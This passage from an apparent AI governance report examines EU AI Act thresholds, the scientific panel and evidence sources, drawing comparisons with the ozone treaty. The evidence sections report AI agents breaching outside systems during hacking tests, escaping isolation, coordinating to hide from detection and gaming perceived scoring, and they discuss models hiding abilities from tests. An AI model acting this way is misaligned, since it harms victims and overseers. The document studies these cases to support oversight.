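The developer now lets the model work for much longer on each question. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. If this one has 10^11 parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes

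$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{3} = 2 \times 10^{14}$$

operations. Working through a problem over a million tokens takes 2 × 10^17, a thousand times as many. None of this counts towards the threshold, because the model is answering questions and its training is over. Suppose that, with this extra effort, it can do whatever the most advanced models can do.

A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations may already belong in the stricter category, because that threshold is only a presumption. Article 51 also covers any model that suitable tests show to have high-impact capabilities, and the developer is supposed to report this itself. But a developer whose model is well below the threshold has little reason to look for evidence that would bring it more duties. It might also sincerely disagree about what the tests show.

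An alert lets outsiders raise the matter. A panel member might notice the model's results on a public test, and colleagues might repeat the test with short and long working times. If 31 members agreed there was reason to suspect the model met the conditions, the panel could send an alert. The AI Office could then ask the developer for its own results and arrange an independent evaluation. That evaluation would need to give the model as much computation as a determined customer could afford, or it might miss the abilities that prompted the alert.

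The Commission could then designate the model as posing systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission would also add the model to the list of systemic-risk models it must publish. The 10^25 threshold and other developers' duties would not change.

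The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the designation procedure. It mentions alerts about concrete risk but not alerts that a model meets the systemic-risk conditions, even though the second ground seems intended for designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* quotes the drafters' explanation that alerts should make the AI Office aware of models that might belong in the systemic-risk category. The omission probably matters little, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. The panel could avoid a dispute over the omission by citing both grounds whenever the evidence supports them.

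Two other limits are more serious. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones available, so a model that only matched the best of two years earlier might not qualify, however dangerous it was. The panel would then have to rely on the concrete-risk ground. Designation also covers only one model at a time, so a rival that used the same method would need its own designation. The first developer could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

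### Rewriting the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, which lets it alter specified parts of a law without a new law being passed. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either body can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three.

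The Commission decides when a change is necessary, which weakens its duty to make one. The panel can advise the Commission but has no formal right to propose a new threshold.

A new threshold might not be the right response to the imaginary model. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 operations would catch that model, but also every other model trained with at least that much computation, including some unremarkable ones. It would still miss a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that made up the difference by working longer on its answers. Adding the computation from use to the training total wouldn't help much, because 10,000 answers of a million tokens each take 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.02 per cent of the current threshold.

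The Commission has said it could add new thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. A useful addition might measure how much a model improves when it has more time to work, but this would first require agreement on a standard test. For one unusual model, an alert from the panel is quicker and more precise than changing the thresholds. If the panel sent the same kind of alert every few months, that would be good evidence that the existing threshold needed changing.

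### The panel's first six months

The panel held its first regular meeting in July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. In late August, after several hacking incidents involving AI models, the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies its first requests for information under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

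On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The panel discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the recent incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every containment breach by a model, including any not yet in the news. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

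The Commission's wording suggests that the panel helped with requests the AI Office was already making, and did not use the formal route that needs 20 supporters. Helping this way was probably faster, but it means the panel has not yet tested whether it can get information that the AI Office isn't already inclined to seek.

The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed members on enforcement and invited them to suggest topics for future work. Members then discussed how to begin work on model evaluations and on risks including cyberattacks, manipulation and chemical or biological weapons.

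The Commission had announced no qualified alert by 25 November 2026. The panel was still settling the scope of its first projects, so it probably hadn't sent one, though the Commission may not have to publish alerts. An alert would have added little, because the AI Office knew about the summer's incidents and was already questioning the companies, so the lack of one isn't a sign of failure. The procedure will matter more when the panel sees something that the AI Office has missed or would rather not pursue.

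### The ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

In 2026 the EU closed a different gap without using the panel, by adding a ninth banned practice to the original eight in Article 5 of the AI Act. The new ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

An alert could not have produced this ban, because alerts concern particular general-purpose models and can lead only to measures against those models. Adding a practice to Article 5 requires ordinary legislation, which the Commission proposes and the Parliament and Council must both approve. They added this ban through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package intended mainly to simplify the Act.

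In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attribute the ban to the "widespread use" of systems that generate such material and the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The legislators regarded this as sexual violence, particularly against women, and wanted to make clear to companies what they had to prevent.

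The explanation for the ban mentions no scientific panel, and the dates rule out a decisive role for the EU's own panel. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2026), only 15 days after the Commission announced the panel's members. The harm was already obvious, as it was when earlier laws against sharing such images were passed.

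Technical knowledge did matter in deciding what to ban, because people can make these images with general image generators as well as with apps designed for the purpose. The ban therefore also applies to a company that puts a system on the market when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent them.

The recitals give examples of suitable steps, such as cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, and filtering its output. The AI Safety Report had covered data cleaning a few months earlier, but there is no evidence that the legislators took the idea from it.

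The ban exempts cartoons, images made with the consent of the person shown and some medical uses. It applies to users only if they set out to make the forbidden material, so using a badly protected system for something lawful remains legal.

The ban's standard for safeguards can also keep up with the technology to some extent. A company's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Companies will therefore have to use better filters as they appear, even if legislators don't amend the law. Someone has to judge what the state of the art is, and national authorities can ask the scientific panel to help, so the panel's main contribution may come after the ban takes effect.

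The three ways of changing the EU's rules compare as follows:

| Route | What it changes | Who can start it | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation, with or without an alert | The status of one model | The panel, by 31 votes, or the Commission | The Commission | Two weeks for the first response to an alert, with no deadline for designation |
| Delegated act | The threshold, or the criteria for designation | The Commission | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months for objections, after the time needed for drafting |
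| Legislation | Anything, including the list of banned practices | The Commission | The Parliament and Council | Just over a year from the proposal for the 2026 package to the start of the imagery ban |

The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. A little over a year is quick for legislation, and about as long as the fastest possible adjustment under the ozone treaty. It was quick partly because hardly anyone wanted to defend nudification apps. A proposal to restrict a profitable kind of model would probably take longer.

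### Revising an international agreement

EU countries have already accepted that the Commission can change parts of the law on their behalf, but governments that signed a treaty on AI would have to decide from scratch who could change its numbers after ratification.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. In 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training, measured in computing operations, and check compliance by tracking AI chips. It would also let a technical body revise definitions or thresholds.

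The case for delegation is mainly about speed. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Over the 26 months that the ozone treaty's HFC amendment took to come into force, the computation needed would fall by a factor of

$$2^{26/12} \approx 4.5,$$

so a limit that was right on the day of the vote would be more than four times too high when it took effect. With the eight months that an ozone adjustment usually takes, the factor is about 1.6. The real rate of improvement is uncertain and may not be steady, but at anything like this pace a fixed limit would soon allow what the treaty was meant to prevent.

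The objections are serious because MIRI's threshold would have much greater consequences than the EU's. A developer that exceeds the EU threshold has to assess risks and report incidents, whereas one that exceeded a treaty limit of this kind could not legally train its model. If a technical body lowered the limit by mistake, it could stop useful work across the world, and governments would find it hard to explain to voters that an unelected committee had done so.

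Governments would also agree to limits they couldn't know in advance. Even the ozone treaty leaves adjustments to governments. The United States and China would give up more control over a technology that both consider vital to their security, and each would suspect the other of trying to influence the body's members.

Sudden changes would cause practical trouble too. Training a large model takes a lot of planning, and developers have to reserve computing power in advance, according to the AI Act's recitals, as quoted by Pinsent Masons. A developer might be halfway through a legal training run when the limit dropped below the run's size. The agreement would have to specify whether the run could continue. If it could, developers would have a reason to start large runs whenever they expected the limit to fall.

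Governments could meet some of these objections by limiting what they delegate. They might let the body move a threshold only within a fixed range, or give themselves a few months to overrule it, as the Parliament and Council can with a delegated act. They might also let it lower a threshold urgently, with the change expiring unless they confirmed it. The 1961 drug convention similarly allows temporary controls while the WHO reviews a substance.

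Governments can delegate numbers more easily than definitions, because they can put upper and lower bounds on a number, while a new definition of "training" could cover activities they never meant to restrict. Out of caution, the EU's legislators kept the list of banned practices for themselves, though they let the Commission change the threshold and the criteria for designation. The imaginary model got much of its ability from computation in use, so it would escape a threshold on training however often the technical body adjusted it. To cover such a model, the body would have to change what the agreement counts, which is the power governments have most reason to withhold.

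## Where an AI panel's evidence would come from

The EU's AI panel can warn officials about a dangerous model only after its members find out that the model is dangerous. Atmospheric scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 in the air without any producer's help.

A model running on a developer's own servers produces no comparable trace. It leaves evidence elsewhere only when it reaches other people's computers, or indirectly through the chips and electricity it uses. An AI panel would have to combine several signals, and developers control access to most of them.

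### Who noticed the 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outside systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. Nobody had planned these break-ins, so they are a fair test of whether outsiders would notice a problem at a developer.

The dates below come mainly from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on government emails and text messages to cover the breach of a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) helps date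 the public announcement of that breach. The Google dates come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), and those for Anthropic's last case come from The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When authorities learned | When the public learned |
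|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 10 July | Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 20 July | Unclear | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | Anthropic, reviewing old tests | 24 July | Unclear | 30 July |
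| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, after its first review had missed it | August | Unclear | 9 September |
| Google | May | Irregular, a testing firm, alerted Google | Late July | Unclear | 18 September |

Google notified authorities at some point, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In its account of its first three cases, Anthropic describes telling Irregular and the affected organisations but mentions no public authority.

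Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that clearly noticed the intrusion by itself. It announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, and the Australian agency learned of its breach from an OpenAI email.

Several of the other discoveries followed from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. It prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its old tests two days later, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, which had run the tests in question. Irregular alerted the other developers in late July, probably as a result. OpenAI's own monitoring had raised an alarm on 19 July, so the company would probably have found its agents' activity anyway. But if Hugging Face hadn't already made the intrusion public, OpenAI could have kept quiet, and the other reviews might not have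 happened.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff decided the test could continue. A panel with access to the same records might have done no better, because the company's own staff had the evidence but didn't understand it.

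Even after the facts came out, people disagreed about what had gone wrong. Irregular said the incidents it was involved in at all four companies were one issue, a test environment that unintentionally had internet access. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) therefore treats them as a failure to manage a supplier more than a sign of what the models can do. The distinction matters for a control list because it determines whether the incidents call for rules on testing or on models.

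But the supplier can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic reports that in all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, so that case didn't depend on an open connection.

### Traces on the open web

The closest match to air sampling is a case that is not in the table. In May, automated accounts began filling DseWiki, an old German website for programmers, with messages to one another. Independent researchers found the accounts in late August while searching the public web for signs of stray AI agents, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits.

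The researchers needed nobody's permission, and the wiki's inactivity helped them. It had seen only about ten edits in the previous 20 years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, so the new activity stood out. Atmospheric scientists measure at remote sites for much the same reason. On a busy website, the messages might have passed for ordinary junk. Even on this wiki, the administrator took them for spam and spent days in June deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

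It was harder to establish whose agents they were. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* reports that about half of the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, and that server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. But anyone can choose such a name, and Microsoft has many other customers. Gulf News reports that OpenAI had not confirmed the link. Air samples were similarly limited because they showed that somebody was making CFC-11 before they showed where.

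Searches of this kind are cheap, and a panel could commission them regularly. But they find only agents that write where others can read. The agent that breached the Medicare portal left its traces on a government server, where outsiders couldn't see them. Agents may also change their behaviour when someone starts monitoring them, which a gas can't do. Some of the messages on the wiki discussed how to avoid detection.

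### Computing records, tests and reports

Records of computing use offer another check that doesn't rely on a developer's word. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and chip makers know where they sent their products. With that information a panel could estimate the size of a training run, much as TEAP estimates emissions from production figures. If 20,000 chips each performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the total would be

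$$20{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{14} \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} = 2.6 \times 10^{25},$$

more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The panel would still have to rule out that the chips were serving customers instead of training a model. Some developers also own their data centres, so no separate cloud company holds the records.

Computing records would not have revealed any of the break-ins, because an agent that attacks a server uses the same chips as one that edits a spreadsheet. In the German wiki case, though, Microsoft's records might have shown which customer's machines sent the messages.

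Public testing is open to almost anyone once a developer releases a model. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), outsiders can test it as they like. Otherwise, they depend on the developer's terms and can lose access. Public tests can reveal a harmful ability that nobody has thought to list, but they start only after release and miss models kept internal. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, and the agent in the Medicare case was also internal.

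Released models usually have safeguards. Anthropic removes some of them when it tests for dangerous abilities, to find out what the underlying model can do. An outside tester with an ordinary account learns mainly how the model behaves with its safeguards in place.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can test models before release, which gives officials time to act. But developers decide whether to hand their models over, and a panel that relied on an institute's results would have none for a model the developer withheld.

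Developers' own safety reports contain the most detail. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A control list might name that kind of ability, and the companies saw the evidence first. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident also contains facts that nobody outside the company could have found. For example, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

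But a developer can report only what it has found and is willing to publish. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July and still overlooked a set that contained the January break-in. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these describe plans for managing risks and are poor evidence of what the companies' models have done.

Incident databases are public, but they depend on others to disclose incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the entry on Anthropic's cases in the OECD's monitor, is dated a month after Anthropic announced them. Its summary was generated by AI. A panel could use these databases to spot patterns across companies, but it would rarely learn of a new problem there first.

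Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knew and when, which no test can. Two insiders told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before the story appeared. OpenAI rejected a separate claim that its lawyers had discouraged employees from investigating the case. A panel can make itself easier for insiders to contact, but it can't plan its work around them, because they come forward when they choose and may know only part of what happened.

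### Models that recognise a test

Test results are the most obvious evidence for an AI panel to use. They have become less reliable since models began to distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026. The summer's incidents showed that models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested.

OpenAI calls one form of this "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its training or test works to score better. Many agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the correct answer to their task. They had read published material about the test and believed the scoring also checked how they had found the answer, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the extra attacks didn't improve their scores.

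Anthropic's models, told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, made a different mistake by mostly treating the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its planned action would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases.

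A test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves better when examined, or more reckless than it is, if the model treats the situation as unreal. Tests of ability are a little easier to interpret, because a model can hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it lacks. A panel can still trust a result showing that a model has a dangerous ability, but a result showing no such ability is much weaker evidence than it used to be.

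Suppose that a fifth of the models a panel examines have some dangerous ability, and that a test finds it nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%.$$

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide the ability. The test then finds it only 45 per cent of the time, and the chance after a clean result becomes

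$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.55}{0.2 \times 0.55 + 0.8} \approx 12\%,$$

five times as high. The figures are invented, but they show how a clean result could mislead a panel that didn't know how often models hide what they can do.

A partial remedy is to read the reasoning that models write before they act. Anthropic could tell from these records which of its models had suspected that a target was real, and OpenAI says it is putting much more computing power into monitoring such reasoning. However, written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model. The developer also holds the records, so a panel that used them to check for hidden abilities would need more cooperation from the developer than a panel that only ran a test.

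### Evaluators inside companies

Independent evaluators placed inside the company could see such records. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what its agents had done. According to The Business Times, the groups found that about 700 agents had acted together and had often tried to hide their actions. METR had access to only some of OpenAI's data.

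OpenAI also asked the groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those were the most important days for the attack, but they exclude both the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June and the week after 13 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own network. A panel trying to work out why nobody had stopped the agents would have found the earlier weeks at least as useful.

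Anthropic has offered METR broader terms, which let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and continues only if both sides consent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

Embedded evaluators can find things that no outsider could, but under voluntary agreements the developer can refuse to admit them or end their access. A law could make access for evaluators a condition of training or selling the most capable models. The evaluators would then also need secure funding from a source other than the developer.

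### Reporting an incident

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, along with six examples. According to news coverage, it promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track", with only an initial notice "as soon as possible". These cases therefore have no fixed deadline.

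A detailed public notice might help others attack a system before its owner has repaired it, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the owner privately. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but emailed the agency 29 days later, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

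Google decided that its AI model's break-ins needed no public announcement, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google argued that the break-ins had done no harm and compared them to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its security. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to look. A mandatory reporting rule would have to cover unauthorised access whether or not it caused harm, or developers could leave out any case they judged harmless.

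Fines would make it riskier to hide an incident, but a determined developer might still succeed if nobody else knew. A reporting duty works better against an unwilling developer if it also applies to testing firms, cloud companies and victims. Irregular knew in late July about break-ins involving all four developers. If the law had required Irregular to report them, the authorities could have known about the Google cases seven weeks before the public did, regardless of Google's views on disclosure.

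The reports also have to reach someone who can see why they matter. OpenAI sent its Medicare email to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident's impact as low. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September, after a minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute.

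A low rating was reasonable for a cybersecurity team, which mainly wants to know how much damage an intruder has done, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. A panel looking for gaps in a control list would care more that an agent had broken into a government system while doing ordinary research on medical spending. If only cybersecurity staff read incident reports, they may file such a case as minor and never pass it on. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce to review how it handles these incidents, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

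### Demanding information

Powers to demand information are the remedy most likely to work when a developer refuses to cooperate, because it can be penalized for not complying. The EU has used its powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic, with help from its scientific panel. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

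A developer can challenge a government's demand for evidence in court or answer it slowly, and it can't hand over evidence of an incident it hasn't detected. A government may also have trouble enforcing a demand against a company with no staff or assets in its territory. The UN panel and the AI Safety Report have no power to make such demands, so they would need a government to do it on their behalf.

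An authority also needs a reason to question a developer. The Alabama subpoena came about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic came later still. To question a developer before it chooses to speak, officials need a lead from someone outside its control, such as a victim, a cloud company, an insider or a researcher searching the web. A government can cheaply give those people a place to send what they find and have experts read it.

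## Industry influence on panels and how it is limited

The experts who judge evidence about AI developers may work for developers or test models for them. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field and needn't disqualify anyone, but they give companies a way to influence a panel's conclusions through its members, the information it receives, the questions it is asked or its funding. The ozone treaty's parties have relied on industry experts since 1989 and have had to deal with all four kinds of influence.

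### Who sits on the panel

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues that the technology panels' judgements were credible largely because engineers from the affected industries helped to make them. An outsider couldn't look up whether an electronics factory could clean its circuit boards without CFCs, but the people who ran the cleaning lines knew or could find out by trying. When they agreed that a use could end by a certain date, other companies could hardly dismiss the finding as the work of people with no factory experience.

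Parson argues that bias was limited because members came from firms with different interests and checked one another. If an engineer from a solvent maker claimed that nothing else cleaned as well, someone from an electronics company that had already switched could contradict him, and a supplier of water-based cleaners would have a commercial reason to do so. Firms also had a selfish reason to send capable people, because the committees were a good place to learn early which alternatives worked.

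The sociologist Brian Gareau gives a less flattering account in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010). He writes that industry supplied most members of the expert panels on CFCs and almost all the early money for finding alternatives. In his view, chemical companies accepted the Protocol only once it was fairly clear that they had profitable alternatives coming, which made the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. Both accounts can be true, since experts may give honest advice that also benefits their employers. Advice that would hurt their employers is a harder test of their honesty.

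The UN panel on AI also admits people from industry. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft lab in Kenya. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that also builds AI models. These five make up an eighth of the panel. No member lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

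A panel member's employer shows where a conflict of interest might arise but is a poor guide to the member's views. It would be more useful to know which members drafted passages relevant to their own employers' products.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows at most two of the panel's 40 members to have the same affiliation. This limits each developer to two seats, but the resolution doesn't limit industry's total share, so ten developers could hold 20 seats between them. Conflicts of interest can also involve states. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

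The AI Safety Report gives companies a smaller role. None of its writers lists a developer as an employer, but Bengio and colleagues had 18 industry reviewers for the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Some reviewers were not developers, such as Deloitte, a consultancy, and Advai, which tests AI systems. No Chinese company took part, nor did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Thirty civil society groups also reviewed the draft, although one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology companies.

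The writers had "full discretion" over the text, so a company could object to a sentence but couldn't remove it. However, the report doesn't include the comments or the writers' replies, so readers can't tell whether a developer persuaded the writers to soften a warning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reviewers' comments with its authors' responses. Few people read them, but outsiders who suspect undue influence can check how the authors handled each comment.

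TEAP also relies on openness about its members' interests. In UNEP's *TEAP members*, Marta Pizano, a co-chair of both TEAP and its methyl bromide committee, declares that she is an independent consultant who often works for the agencies that carry out the Protocol's projects. She also says she has been involved with methyl bromide users. In UNEP's *Refrigeration TOC members*, Roberto Peixoto, an engineering professor in Brazil who co-chairs the refrigeration committee, declares consultancy work on refrigeration and air conditioning.

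Leading these committees well would be hard without industry contacts. Declarations of interest let a government that dislikes a finding see who was involved and raise a specific objection, though they don't remove the conflicts.

### Who supplies the information

Methyl bromide tested Parson's argument in a case where many users had little to gain from switching. Developed countries were supposed to stop producing and importing the fumigant by 2005, apart from the quarantine and pre-shipment uses and any "critical uses" that the parties approved. A request for a critical use went through four steps:

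1. Growers applied to their own government, with evidence on yields, costs and the alternatives they had tried.
2. The government combined the applications it supported into a nomination.
3. TEAP's methyl bromide committee checked the nomination against the parties' criteria, asked for missing data and recommended how much to approve.
4. The parties decided.

Much of the evidence therefore came from people who wanted to keep using the gas. The dispute was sharpest over the American nomination for 2005, mainly for crops such as tomatoes and strawberries. The parties failed to settle it at their 2003 meeting, so they had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004.

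| American methyl bromide | Tonnes | Share of the 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit in 2003 and 2004 | 7,659 | 30% |
| Requested for critical uses in 2005 | 9,921 | 39% |
| Critical uses approved in March 2004 | 8,942 | 35% |
| New production and imports allowed for those uses | 7,659 | 30% |

The United States requested more in the year of the supposed phase-out than the treaty had allowed it the year before. Governments set the 30 per cent ceiling on new supply as a political compromise, and users had to draw the rest from existing stocks. The parties later raised the approved total to about 9,553 tonnes, or 96 per cent of the request.

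American companies held large stocks of methyl bromide, but the US government at first treated the total as confidential business information, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how much new production growers needed.

Gareau blames the delay partly on the experts. He argues that their community's ties to the methyl bromide industry led them to disagree about whether the alternatives were feasible, and that scientific uncertainty gave private interests room to influence the outcome. He also stresses pressure from the US government, which in 2003 threatened to leave the treaty.

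The ties probably mattered, but rivals also had trouble checking one another because evidence from one place did not always apply in another. A solvent that cleans circuit boards in one factory will probably do so in another, but alternatives to methyl bromide depended more on local conditions. The Netherlands had stopped fumigating soil with methyl bromide by the early 1990s, but a Californian grower could fairly reply that his pests, climate and pesticide rules were different. Outsiders then had trouble telling a real difficulty from an excuse. Makers of rival fumigants had a reason to challenge the growers, though they had an obvious interest of their own.

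The exemptions shrank over time. The last one the United States received, for 2016, was about 235 tonnes, less than 3 per cent of the 2005 figure. Annual review by a committee with industry ties therefore didn't stop the phase-out, but the phase-out took 11 years longer than planned.

AI panels depend on developers for much of their evidence, as the 2026 break-ins showed. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. A modest start would be to state beside each important result who ran the test, who paid for it and whether the developer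 could have stopped publication.

Outside evaluators are one remedy, but many depend on developers too. An evaluator that earns equal fees from four developers loses a quarter of its income if one of them drops it. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs access to the models. METR, for instance, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it relies on their cooperation.

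Several members of the EU's panel have worked for organisations that test AI models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for developers including OpenAI, and Charlotte Stix was working there when she helped to write the AI Safety Report. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. This does not show that they would be lenient with developers. Hobbhahn co-wrote a paper on models that recognise tests, which weakened confidence in the kind of testing Apollo does.

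The EU's rules may not cover indirect ties to AI providers. The European Commission's regulation bars panel members from being employed by a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. An evaluator's employee usually has a contract with the evaluator rather than the provider, so the ban doesn't seem to apply.

The declaration form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also covers ties that the ban does not. Applicants must list jobs, consultancies and advisory roles from the past five years in organisations with an interest in the panel's field. They must also disclose research support that such organisations gave to them or their research body. The panel can therefore take these ties into account when it divides up its work.

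The AI Office is also developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from developers. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free of a developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026 and suggested changes to the criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office had selected the organisations partly for their experience of evaluating such models, so some were presumably commenting on a test they would later have to pass. This is a small example of the same problem, though evaluators also know best where developers apply pressure.

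A score may suit this market better than a pass-or-fail test, because banning all payments from developers could exclude most evaluators with relevant experience. The scheme has no track record yet, and the AI Office says its views may change.

### Who sets the questions

The wording of a question can favour an industry before any expert tries to answer it. For CFCs, the parties exempted only "essential" uses, such as asthma inhalers. These uses had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no feasible substitute. In 1997 the parties adopted a looser test for methyl bromide. A use was critical if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to the crop and the local conditions.

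Gareau regards this change as the most important difference between the two phase-outs. The parties had moved from protecting society's general welfare to protecting the market position of particular users, whose strawberries and tomatoes mattered little to the world economy. The looser test has some merit, since a farmer who loses a harvest suffers real harm, but it largely determined the committee's answers. Even a committee with no links to industry would have had to support an exemption for a grower who could show that no affordable alternative worked on his land. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the experts couldn't have solved this problem, because it came from the criteria that governments had set.

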